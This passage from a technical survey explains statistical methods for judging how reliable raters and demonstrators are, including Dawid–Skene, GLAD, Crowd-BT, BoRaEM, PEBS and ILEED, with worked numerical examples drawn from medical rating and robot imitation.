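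Goldhaber and Chaplin (2015) replied that a value-added measure can fail Rothstein's test without being biased. Suppose a school gives one fifth-grade teacher the pupils with the highest fourth-grade scores. Those pupils will tend to have made unusual progress in fourth grade, so their fifth-grade teacher will seem to have caused it. But if the measure already adjusts for fourth-grade scores, this sorting doesn't bias it. The sorting then causes bias only if the school also uses information that the measure lacks, such as a parent's insistence on a particular teacher.

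Kane and Staiger's experiment is a more direct reply, but a limited one, because head teachers chose which pairs of teachers could swap classes and probably left out the cases where they cared most about who taught whom. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) studied a much larger set of schools and found that when a teacher with high value added joined a grade, the grade's average scores rose by about the predicted amount. Rothstein answered that the incoming pupils' earlier scores tended to rise as well, which suggested moderate bias. The two sides still disagree about why those earlier scores rose.

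Rating companies can largely avoid this argument, because a computer that assigns prompts can record every fact it uses, whereas a head teacher's reasons for placing a pupil are mostly kept in memory. If the computer sends long prompts to fast readers, the analyst can adjust for length and still compare the raters fairly. The comparison may be biased if a project manager assigns the awkward prompts by hand or raters can skip prompts they dislike, since the reasons for those choices may not be recorded.

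### Experts who share no cases

Having each expert judge different cases costs the least, and most records of professional work are arranged this way. A developer may be able to check only a few decisions per expert. Checking 20 decisions gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, the same as a 20-question entry test.

Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality*, also use the unchecked decisions to estimate experts' accuracy. They train a separate model on each expert's decisions to predict what that expert would decide in a given case. They combine the models to get a prediction for every case, with a measure of confidence, and use these predictions to score each expert. The scores only rank the experts, so the method converts them into estimates of accuracy,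 using the few trusted answers and artificial experts whose accuracy is known. It then uses either this estimate or the share of correct answers among the checked cases, whichever is likely to have less error, or a mixture if neither is clearly better.

Suppose the models estimate that a doctor is right 82% of the time, with a typical error of 6 points, and the estimate from 20 checked cases is 70%, with a typical error of 9. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the models' estimate about 69% of the weight. The combined estimate is about 78%, with a typical error of 5 points. As more cases are checked, they get more of the weight.

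Dong and colleagues report an improvement of up to 88% over the strongest alternative when trusted answers were scarce. But their method assumes that all the experts' cases come from the same distribution. If one specialist gets all the hard prompts, the models trained on the other experts' answers have no such prompts in their training data, so their predictions are a poor standard for judging the specialist. The method also relies on what the other experts would do, so someone who is right when most of them are wrong can get a low score. Assigning cases at random would satisfy the assumption about distributions without requiring any two experts to judge the same case.

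Sometimes a developer instead wants to find people who know something that an AI system doesn't. Accuracy is a bad test of this. An emergency doctor may overreact to every low blood count, and so make more mistakes than the system, but still notice that a patient seems confused, which the system can't detect.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for such knowledge. Let *X* be the information available to an algorithm, *Y* the right answer and *Ŷ* the expert's answer. If the expert adds nothing, then once we know *X*, learning *Ŷ* tells us nothing more about *Y*. The test has four steps:

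1. Find pairs of cases that look the same, or nearly the same, to the algorithm.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two answers.
3. Count the expert's errors after the swaps, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. See how often the shuffled answers do at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the expert was probably using something outside *X*.

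Suppose ten pairs of patients look identical to the algorithm, and in each pair one patient needed a hospital bed and the other didn't. The doctor admitted exactly one patient from each pair and chose correctly nine times. Coin tosses would do that well only about 1% of the time. Pairs in which both patients needed a bed, or in which the doctor admitted both, don't affect the result, because swapping the doctor's two decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged.

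Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors used relevant information that the score left out.

A developer could use an AI grader's verdict as *X* and test whether a doctor's ratings add anything to it. Ratings from a doctor who passes may be worth paying for even if the grader is right more often. The test doesn't show how to combine the ratings with the verdict, and it needs trusted answers for the paired cases. It can also wrongly pass a doctor if the pairs aren't alike enough, since the doctor may just be responding to a difference that is also available to the algorithm.

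### A design for a rating platform

Unlike hospitals, rating platforms can give hard cases to beginners without putting patients at risk, and can have thirty doctors judge the same reply. Suppose a developer has $66,000 to pay 30 doctors $150 an hour to compare pairs of medical replies. Each comparison takes six minutes, so it costs $15.

A computer should draw the rater for each prompt at random, but the raters don't all need an equal chance of being drawn. If a liver specialist gets 80% of the liver prompts and the other doctors share the rest, the analyst can still compare them fairly on liver prompts, as long as chance decides which of those prompts each doctor gets. Raters shouldn't choose their prompts, and the platform should record every prompt they skip.

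Random routing makes the raters' prompts equally hard on average, but with only about 130 comparisons per doctor, luck still matters. Giving everyone some of the same items removes part of that luck. If two raters are each right with probability *p* on *n* items, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

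If two experts are each right 80% of the time and judge separate sets of 40 items, the standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is 8.9 percentage points. If they judge the same 40 items and their results have a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 7.5 points, because an unusually hard item tends to lower both experts' scores.

A shared block of 40 items can't cover all of medicine, so the developer should also send out some other items, each to two randomly chosen raters. These items link raters who would otherwise have few items in common. Suppose each score is the quality of the reply plus the rater's generosity plus noise. If two groups of raters share no items, low scores from one group could mean harsh raters or bad replies, and no one could tell which from the scores alone.

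The pattern of links matters as well as the number. If 30 raters form a chain in which each shares items only with the next, errors add up along the chain. When each link measures the difference between neighbours with a standard error of 5 points, the standard error between the first rater and the last is 5 × √29, or about 27 points. If 400 linking items go to random pairs instead, each rater shares items with about 17 of the 29 others, and almost any two raters are linked through several colleagues.

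The budget could be spent like this:

| Purpose | Items | Judgements per item | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared block | 40 | 30 | $18,000 |
| Linking items | 400 | 2 | $12,000 |
| Ordinary items | 2,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| Trusted answers for the shared block, from three senior specialists spending 20 minutes each | the same 40 | 3 | $6,000 |
| Total | 2,440 | | $66,000 |

If the developer used its whole budget to get one judgement per item, it would have 4,400 labelled items. Comparing the doctors therefore means labelling 1,960 fewer items, a reduction of about 45%. The items with several judgements have more reliable labels, which partly makes up for this. Instead of using senior specialists, the developer could use a statistical model such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates the doctors' accuracy from their overlapping answers alone.

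Even at this price, the comparison has a standard error of 7.5 points, so it will usually identify a doctor who is 20 points worse than a colleague but not one who is 5 points worse. Halving the standard error would take 160 shared items, and having all 30 doctors judge them would cost $72,000, more than the entire budget.

Doing this in two rounds is cheaper. The developer can use the first 40 items to drop the weakest doctors, then give 120 new shared items to the ten who seem best. The second round costs $36,000, half of it for trusted answers. The developer should compare the ten on the new items alone, because luck on the first 40 helped select them. That gives a standard error of about 4.3 points.

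## Estimating rater reliability from agreement

When several raters judge the same items, their agreements and disagreements are evidence of who is reliable, even if nobody supplies the right answers.

An agreement rate uses that information badly. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that when two raters disagree, the rate doesn't show which is better. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can make good raters look poor. Suppose 95% of replies are safe and two raters each judge 90% of replies correctly. They agree on 82% of replies. Two people who said "safe" just as often, but at random, would agree on 76%, so the two raters' kappa is only 0.25.

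### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) covers patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and nobody knows the true answers. Its model estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when each label is the true one. One rater might call 90% of harmful replies harmful, but also 30% of safe ones. Let *θⱼ*(*k*, *l*) be the probability that rater *j* gives label *l* when the true label is *k*, and let *πₖ* be the share of all items whose true label is *k*. If raters make their errors independently, we can multiply their probabilities. We don't know the true label, so we add up the possibilities:

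P(all labels on item *i*) = Σₖ *πₖ* Πⱼ *θⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*)

where *yᵢⱼ* is the label that rater *j* gave to item *i*. The best estimates of *π* and *θ* are the values that make the whole set of collected labels most probable.

No formula gives those values directly, but each half of the problem is easy once we have the other half. If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the confusion matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, Bayes's rule would give us the probability of each true label. The method therefore starts with a guess and alternates between two steps:

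1. Estimate the labels. The probability that item *i* truly has label *k* is proportional to *πₖ* Πⱼ *θⱼ*(*k*, *yᵢⱼ*).
2. Estimate the raters. *θⱼ*(*k*, *l*) is the sum of those probabilities over the items that rater *j* labelled *l*, divided by their sum over all the items that rater *j* labelled. *πₖ* is their average over all items.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, though the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

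Here is one round with three raters and six replies. The starting guess is the share of raters who called the reply harmful.

| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Chance it is harmful, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | safe | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | harmful | safe | harmful | 67% | 78% |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 2% |
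| 5 | safe | safe | harmful | 33% | 12% |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | 0% | 2% |

The starting chances add up to 2.67 harmful replies out of six, so *π* for "harmful" is 44%. Rater A called replies 1, 2 and 3 harmful, and their chances add up to 2.33. We therefore estimate that A recognises 2.33 / 2.67 = 87.5% of harmful replies. The same counting gives the rest of the matrices:

| | Calls a harmful reply harmful | Calls a safe reply harmful |
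|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 87.5% | 20% |
| Rater B | 62.5% | 10% |
| Rater C | 75% | 30% |

We can now update reply 2, which A and B called harmful and C called safe:

harmful: 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.0608

safe: 0.556 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0078

The new chance that it is harmful is 0.0608 / (0.0608 + 0.0078), or 89%. Reply 3 also got two votes out of three, but its chance of being harmful rises only to 78%. B rarely calls a safe reply harmful, so B's vote against reply 2 would have been stronger evidence of harm than C's.

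After many more rounds, the estimates converge on A being right every time, but six replies are far too few to support that conclusion. Analysts usually guard against this by adding small made-up counts to every cell of the matrices, so that the estimated rates for a rater with little data can't reach 0% or 100%.

The model can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose a label that is right for only 20% of items. Both often give that label by mistake, and the third rater is more accurate than either, so the majority's label has an 11% chance of being right. A biased rater can also be useful. If a rater calls nearly everything harmful, their verdict of "safe" is strong evidence. But a rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the truth has no effect on the result.

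Estimating each rater's reliability from agreement takes at least three raters. For labels with two options, such as "harmful" and "safe", the model has to estimate how common "harmful" is and two error rates per rater. With two raters, that makes five unknowns, but their answers supply only three independent numbers. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Even then, the labels would look the same if everybody had swapped "harmful" and "safe", so the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

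Researchers now use the same model on AI raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each may have its own bias. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine two language models' classifications of code comments. Because the study had only two raters, it needed outside information, so it took its starting values from 400 comments that people had labelled.

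### Two equally good raters

Suppose Ruth and Omar are equally good. Each judges 95% of easy items and 65% of hard items correctly. Ruth's work is 80% easy items and Omar's is 20%, so their overall accuracies are

Ruth: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89

Omar: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71

Dawid–Skene cannot represent this. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that a rater behaves the same way throughout, and that an item affects the rater's answer only through its true label. Hard and easy harmful replies therefore go into the same row of the matrix. Ruth gets about 0.89 and Omar about 0.71, so a company that keeps only raters above 0.80 would dismiss Omar.

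The error also affects the labels. If Ruth and Omar disagree about an item that nobody else has rated, and both labels are equally common, the model gives Ruth's answer a 77% chance of being right. The true chance is 50%, because they are equally accurate on any given item.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) claim the opposite, that their reliability scores don't unfairly penalise raters who judged many ambiguous comparisons. Their method, RGPO, applies Dawid–Skene to preference votes with three possible labels: first reply better, second reply better, or tie. A rater's score is the average of the three entries for correct answers in the rater's confusion matrix. They say the scores account for difficulty because RGPO estimates the raters and the true preferences together.

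Estimating the true answers along with the matrices doesn't correct for difficulty, because the answers themselves contain no information about it. If we gave the method every true answer in advance, it would fill in the matrices by simple counting, and Ruth would still get 0.89 and Omar 0.71. The method's uncertainty about ambiguous comparisons doesn't help either. If it gives each reply a 50% chance of being better, a rater's vote adds half a success and half a failure to the matrix, whichever way the rater voted. A correct vote on a clear comparison adds almost a full success, so a rater with many close calls ends up with a lower score.

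The claim has some truth for ties. The score gives equal weight to the three true labels, so a rater who happens to get many real ties doesn't score lower just because ties are harder to recognise. But when one reply really is better, the score doesn't adjust for how hard the comparison is. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) states that Dawid–Skene doesn't account for difficulty.

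RGPO may still be useful. Huang and colleagues trained chatbots on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including some experts. RGPO discards comparisons that it classes as ties and gives more weight to those where reliable raters agree. The table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8B, beat an older version of GPT-4 on a set of difficult requests.

| How the team prepared the comparisons | Win rate |
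|---|---|
| Every vote counts equally | 43.7% |
| Same, without the comparisons that raters felt least sure about | 45.2% |
| RGPO without estimating reliability | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weighting by agreement | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 46.6% |

Dropping the comparisons that raters felt unsure about was enough to produce about half of the gain. RGPO also drops many comparisons, classing 29% as ties, against 12% under equal voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, two of the three training methods did slightly worse on this test with RGPO than without it.

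The reliability scores deserve less trust. Many of the lowest ones on MultiPref belonged to people who had rated very little, and shrinkage would reduce this problem. The public data for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 doesn't identify the raters, so the team treated all the scores listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The resulting reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but they can't be used to tell which people were reliable.

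### Adding difficulty to the model

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give each item its own difficulty. In their model, GLAD,

P(rater labels the item correctly) = σ(ability × easiness)

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) is the logistic function. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative one means that the rater tends to give the wrong answer. GLAD estimates abilities, easiness and true labels together by EM. If good raters split over an item, the model rates it as hard, and a wrong answer there costs a rater little.

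This solves the problem of Ruth and Omar, because the model can reproduce both records while giving them the same ability. If both have an ability of 1, and easiness is 2.94 for the easy items and 0.62 for the hard ones, the model gives σ(2.94) = 0.95 on the easy items and σ(0.62) = 0.65 on the hard ones.

In one simulation, Whitehill and colleagues made half of the images hard. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. Majority vote got 11.2% of labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper reports 25 good labellers for every bad one, but this ratio must be reversed, since a majority vote among that many good labellers would almost never be wrong. The result therefore applies to a crowd with very few good labellers.

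In a test on real data, twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote.

GLAD is related to item response theory, the method from educational testing mentioned earlier, but test designers normally have an answer key, whereas GLAD has to infer one. In the simplest item response model, named after Georg Rasch, the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). GLAD multiplies instead of subtracting, so its hardest items reduce everyone to guessing, however able they are. In the Rasch model, a candidate with an ability of 3 answers a question with a difficulty of 2 correctly 73% of the time, while one with an ability of 0 does so 12% of the time. The Rasch model therefore suits questions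 that experts can answer and others can't, while GLAD is better suited to items like blurred photographs.

### Reliability in comparisons

Most raters of chatbots choose between two replies. In the Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier, a rater picks the better reply with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two replies' scores. The gap is a natural measure of difficulty, because the choice is harder when the scores are close. But the model treats all raters as equally reliable, so researchers have used two main ways to add a number for each rater's reliability.

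Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT:

P(rater picks the better reply) = *η* σ(gap) + (1 − *η*) σ(−gap)

A rater with *η* = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with *η* = 0.5 picks at random, and one with *η* = 0 reverses every preference. Random votes don't affect the scores, and the model flips reversed votes back.

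The alternative is the rationality parameter, *β*:

P(rater picks the better reply) = σ(*β* × gap)

Again, *β* = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, *β* = 0 means random choice, and a negative *β* means reversed preferences. The two versions differ when the gap is wide.

| Gap between the replies | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, *η* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 65% | 58% | 62% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 81% | 86% |
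| 8 | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

A rater with a low *β* struggles with close calls but gets obvious ones right. In Crowd-BT, a rater with *η* = 0.9 gets at least 10% of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, so Crowd-BT better describes someone who sometimes clicks without reading.

To estimate *β*, we have to know how hard the rater's comparisons were. Suppose a rater picks the better reply 60% of the time. If the gaps were all 0.5, then *β* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.81, which is close to the standard of *β* = 1. If the gaps were all 2.94, *β* would be 0.14, and the rater would be barely better than chance. Ruth and Omar are equally reliable on this measure. With *β* = 1 for both and gaps of either 2.94 or 0.62, the model predicts that Ruth picks the better reply 89% of the time and Omar 71%.

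In practice, the gaps are unknown too. The usual method again alternates, estimating the scores with the raters' reliability fixed and then their reliability with the scores fixed. Doubling every gap and halving every *β* gives the same predictions, so the analyst also has to fix the scale. Other people must also judge some of the replies Omar judges, as in the overlap design described earlier, or the model can't separate his reliability from the difficulty of his comparisons.

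### Hard because they need knowledge

Some comparisons are hard even though the gap in quality between the two replies is large. Suppose two replies give different doses of a drug for a patient with liver disease, and one of the doses would be dangerous. A liver specialist picks the safe reply 95% of the time. Nine general raters can't tell which dose is safe, so each of them picks the safe reply half the time.

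The true gap is at least 2.94. But if all ten raters were assigned *β* = 1 based on other work, and only 54.5% of their votes went to the safe reply, the model estimates a gap of just ln(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.18. The developer's reward model would then learn that the safe dose and the dangerous one are almost equally good.

The specialist's consistent choices also barely affect the estimate of *β*, because with a gap of 0.18 even a perfect rater should pick the better reply only about 54% of the time. One number per rater can't show that nine people are reliable in general but know nothing about livers, so the next section covers a *β* that varies by topic.

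### Gains in practice

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces BoRaEM, a faster way to estimate *β*, and compares it with older methods on two public datasets. In one, 4,091 workers picked the older person from pairs of faces, and the researchers checked the results against real ages. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method ordered two items correctly.

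| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face dataset, estimating reliability gained a fifth of a percentage point, even with 250,249 comparisons to learn from. The dataset's organisers had already removed workers who failed gold questions, which were pairs with a large age difference, so the model had little left to correct.

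Shejole and colleagues then put bad workers back in by adding artificial ones, making up as much as 44% of the workforce, who chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen or deliberately reversed the answer. Plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods held up best. Reliability estimates therefore matter most to a developer who has no gold questions, or whose raters have found a way past them.

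Estimating rater reliability can also make results worse. When Shejole and colleagues simulated workers who varied in skill but never reversed their answers, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM if there were few comparisons. BoRaEM has to estimate an extra number for every worker, and with little data those estimates are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues suggest starting Crowd-BT with every rater at *η* = 1 or, if there may be many bad raters, with each rater's score on a handful of gold pairs.

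BoRaEM is guaranteed to get close to the best solution available in each round, but the proof assumes that each pair and the worker who judges it are chosen at random, with every worker and every item equally likely. A company that sends its hardest prompts to specialists breaks this assumption. The proof also requires all scores to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the widest possible gap is 0.2, and at that gap even a perfect worker picks the better item only 55% of the time. The guarantee doesn't apply outside these conditions, though BoRaEM may still work well there, as it did on the face data.

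### Correcting for how raters use a scale

When raters give scores instead of choosing between replies, they also differ in generosity. One rater might give two replies 70 and 90 out of 100, while a stricter one gives them 20 and 50. Raj's method, PEBS, fits a straight line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset measures how generous the rater is, and the slope measures how far apart the rater places good and bad replies. PEBS then shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the average.

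Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a public dataset of people from 75 countries who scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a new score fell 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the offsets, since estimating only those reduced the error by 7.46%. Predictions got worse for 28% of raters. The method barely improved predictions on MultiPref, whose raters choose from ordered categories instead of a continuous scale.

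The PEBS correction doesn't change which of two replies scores higher, as long as the rater's slope is positive. The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without individual slopes and offsets. A developer can use PEBS to find out that one rater's 50 means the same as another's 90, which matters when training depends on the size of a score, but not to find out which of two raters is right.

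A low slope can come from disagreement as well as carelessness. The reward model learned from everyone's pooled preferences, so a careful specialist who disagrees with the pool will also have a low slope. Raj finds that the differences in slope on PRISM come much more from differences in what people value than from random noise.

### When most raters are wrong together

Like simple averaging, models that infer true answers from votes fail when most raters make the same mistake, because the models treat that mistake as the true answer.

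Suppose five doctors rate medical replies. On 20% of the items, four of them follow an old dosing guideline and are wrong, while the fifth knows the new guideline and is right. On the other 80%, each doctor is right 95% of the time, independently. Dawid–Skene would choose the majority's rating on every item.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy that the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four doctors | 0.76 | about 0.96 |
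| The doctor who knows the new guideline | 0.96 | about 0.76 |

The scores are the reverse of what they should be. Hiring ten more doctors who learned the old guideline would increase the model's confidence in the wrong answers. GLAD would do no better, because the affected items produce a four-to-one vote, much as an easy item does when one rater makes a mistake.

Such errors have misled analysts working with real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes three hearing tests that 666 people took. Using the tests' agreement, a model of the Dawid–Skene type estimated that one test gave false alarms for 12.9% of people with normal hearing and missed 15.9% of hearing problems. When the test was compared with a trusted diagnosis, the rates were 40.1% and 33.6%.

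In another of Spencer's examples, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. The agreement among their answers suggested that a question about their worst grade missed only 1.2% of those who had received a D or an F, but university records showed that it missed 25%. Someone who hides or forgets a bad grade when answering one question will probably do the same on the next, and the model counts those consistent answers as true.

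Spencer explains that the estimates tend to err in this direction because the model is fitted by finding the hidden "truth" that best matches the raters' answers. Under fairly general conditions, this makes the estimated error rates lower than the real ones. This can happen even when the model's confidence is high. Passonneau and Carpenter used Dawid–Skene to label the meanings of words from up to 25 online workers' answers per sentence, and it gave high confidence for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had rarely agreed. That confidence is justified only if the workers weren't making the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators all tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily share errors too.

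The developer therefore still needs some trusted answers, but can choose which items to get them for. The most informative items are those on which one rater disagrees with a confident consensus. In the five-doctor example, the doctor who knows the new guideline disagrees with the consensus on 24% of items and is right in about five out of six of those disagreements. If a senior specialist checked ten of them, about eight would go in that doctor's favour, compared with almost none for a careless doctor. The developer can then hold the checked answers fixed in the model, as Whitehill and colleagues suggest, and estimate everyone's reliability again. But ten corrected answers won't outweigh hundreds of shared errors, so the specialist also has to find out what the disputed items have in common, and the developer has to correct the labels on all of them.

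## Using experts who are good at different things

Most of the methods described so far give each expert a single score. But one surgeon may be the best at cutting a gallbladder free and only average at stitching, while a colleague has the opposite strengths. If a developer trains an AI to imitate only the surgeon with the higher overall score, the AI also learns that surgeon's weaker skill, and averaging the two surgeons gives mediocre work at both stages. To do better, the developer has to estimate how good each surgeon is at each stage.

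### A model of who is good at what

ILEED, the method Beliaev and colleagues developed, needs only recordings labelled with who made them. It gives each situation *s* a list of numbers, *f*(*s*), for how much the situation calls for each of several skills. Each demonstrator *i* gets a matching list, *ωᵢ*, for how good they are at each skill. Nobody tells the method what the skills are. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up gives the demonstrator's expertise in that situation:

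ρ = σ(*f*(*s*) · *ωᵢ*)

where σ is again the logistic function. ILEED then treats the demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of the best policy, *b*, and random choice among *K* possible actions:

P(demonstrator takes action *a*) = ρ × *b*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ) / *K*

A demonstrator with expertise ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ = 0 picks actions at random. For robot movements, which vary continuously, lower expertise instead means that the demonstrator's movements scatter more widely around the best one.

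The method fits the best policy, the skills and the demonstrators' abilities together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. As in Dawid–Skene, each estimate helps improve the others. A better estimate of the best policy shows who departs from it, and the method can then discount those people's actions.

The table adapts an example from the paper. Ana is an expert at cutting and Ben at stitching, and each stage has three possible moves. Each figure is how often that person or model makes the right move.

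| Stage | Best policy | Ana | Ben | Plain cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Stitching | 80% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

ILEED estimates Ana's expertise at stitching as 0.14. That accounts for her record, because 0.14 × 80% + 0.86 × 33% is about 40%.

The recordings of cutting alone would fit another explanation equally well, in which the best policy makes the right move every time, Ana's expertise is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that situations that require a mix of skills can rule out such alternatives, but only if the method already has the right list of skills for each situation.

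This ambiguity makes no difference to a robot that always makes its most probable move, since the right move is the most probable under either explanation. The same is true under plain cloning if errors really are random, because they spread evenly over the possible moves and don't change which is most popular. In that case, estimating expertise is mainly useful when there are too few recordings to show the most popular move clearly, or when the robot needs the exact probabilities.

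### What ILEED gained

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, but eight of those 21 are ties at the precision shown in their tables. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from telling demonstrators apart. In one simulated task, all ten demonstrators were equally reliable, acting correctly 99% of the time, yet ILEED scored 0.94 and plain cloning 0.63. Allowing for random slips may have been enough to produce that difference.

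The results on the nut task, which uses the six robot operators described earlier, support the same conclusion. The table compares ILEED with the version of cloning that considers recent moments.

| Demonstrators | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| The two beginners | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| The two adequate operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| The two experienced operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Beginners and experienced operators | 73.3% | 77.3% |
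| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED helped most when both operators were at the same level, and not at all with all six. If it worked by separating good operators from bad ones, it should have helped most with mixed groups. Each figure averages only three runs, and larger groups also supplied more data, which left less room for improvement. Still, these results are weak evidence that ILEED helped by estimating expertise.

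Neither experiment let expertise vary with the situation, because doing so had not improved the results. Beliaev and colleagues ran the only experiment that let it vary. They put three small computer-game tasks in a row: unlocking a door, crossing a gap in a strip of lava and walking to a green square. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one task but acted correctly only some of the time on the other two, and at random otherwise. The table gives average scores, where 1 is about the maximum.

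| How often demonstrators acted correctly outside their own task | Best demonstrator | Plain cloning | ILEED, one score per person | Full ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators were real specialists, one score per person was far from enough. The full method, ILEED, clearly beat the best demonstrator but still mostly failed to unlock the door. When the demonstrators acted correctly half the time outside their own task, the best of them beat ILEED, 0.90 to 0.86.

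The method's theory assumes that every demonstrator sometimes faces every situation. This assumption fails when one surgeon at a hospital takes all the worst cases, because you then can't tell from the recordings whether an unusual move is brilliant or careless. The theory also assumes that errors are random, which is wrong when beginners all make the same mistake.

### When a model can beat its best teacher

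A model can outperform every person it learned from if those people are right about different things. For example, three surgeons with different specialties might each be right about 90% of decisions in their own field and less often in the other two. Here, every decision has two options, the three fields come up equally often, and the surgeons make their errors independently.

| Accuracy outside own field | Each surgeon overall | Majority of the three | Following the specialist |
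|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 93% | 90% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 90% |
| 30% | 50% | 47% | 90% |

In the top row, two competent colleagues who agree with each other are better evidence than one specialist. In the middle row, following the majority is still better than copying any single surgeon, but following the specialist is much better. In the bottom row, the majority outvotes the specialist so often that copying any one of the three surgeons would be better than following the majority.

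Weighting each person's vote by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is their accuracy on that kind of decision, gives the best result in every row. The specialist's vote has a weight of 2.2. Two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.8, enough to overrule the specialist, but if each is right only 60% of the time, their combined weight is 0.8. The developer therefore needs to estimate each person's accuracy by field, not just overall.

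The advantage of combining specialists grows when a task has several steps. Suppose an operation requires one decision from each of the three fields, and all three must be right. A surgeon who is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time outside it succeeds 32% of the time. A model that follows the right specialist at each step succeeds 73% of the time. However, combining the specialists cannot give the model a skill that none of them has shown.

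### Demonstrators who make the same mistakes

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) drops the assumption that errors are random. In its model, every recorded action comes from either a good policy or a bad one. All demonstrators share these two policies and differ only in how often they follow the good one.

One method trains a classifier to estimate who performed each action. Suppose Ana follows a good policy 90% of the time and a bad one otherwise, Ben follows the good policy only 10% of the time, and each supplies half of the recordings. An action almost certainly came from the good policy if the classifier gives a 90% chance that it is Ana's, and from the bad policy if the classifier gives a 10% chance. The method starts with guesses about how often Ana and Ben follow the good policy, uses them to score every action, updates the guesses from the scores, and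 repeats.

The recordings can't show which policy is the good one, so an expert checks five of the actions. In tests, checking just one worked about as well. With these trusted answers, there is no need for the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that most people do better than chance.

The robot then practises in a simulator, using the scores as its reward. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots, with six demonstrators who followed the good policy only 5–15% of the time. With a four-legged robot, their method earned an average reward of about 5,900, compared with about 1,500 for plain cloning and about 1,400 for ILEED. Neither of those practised in the simulator, but other methods that did also stayed below 1,500.

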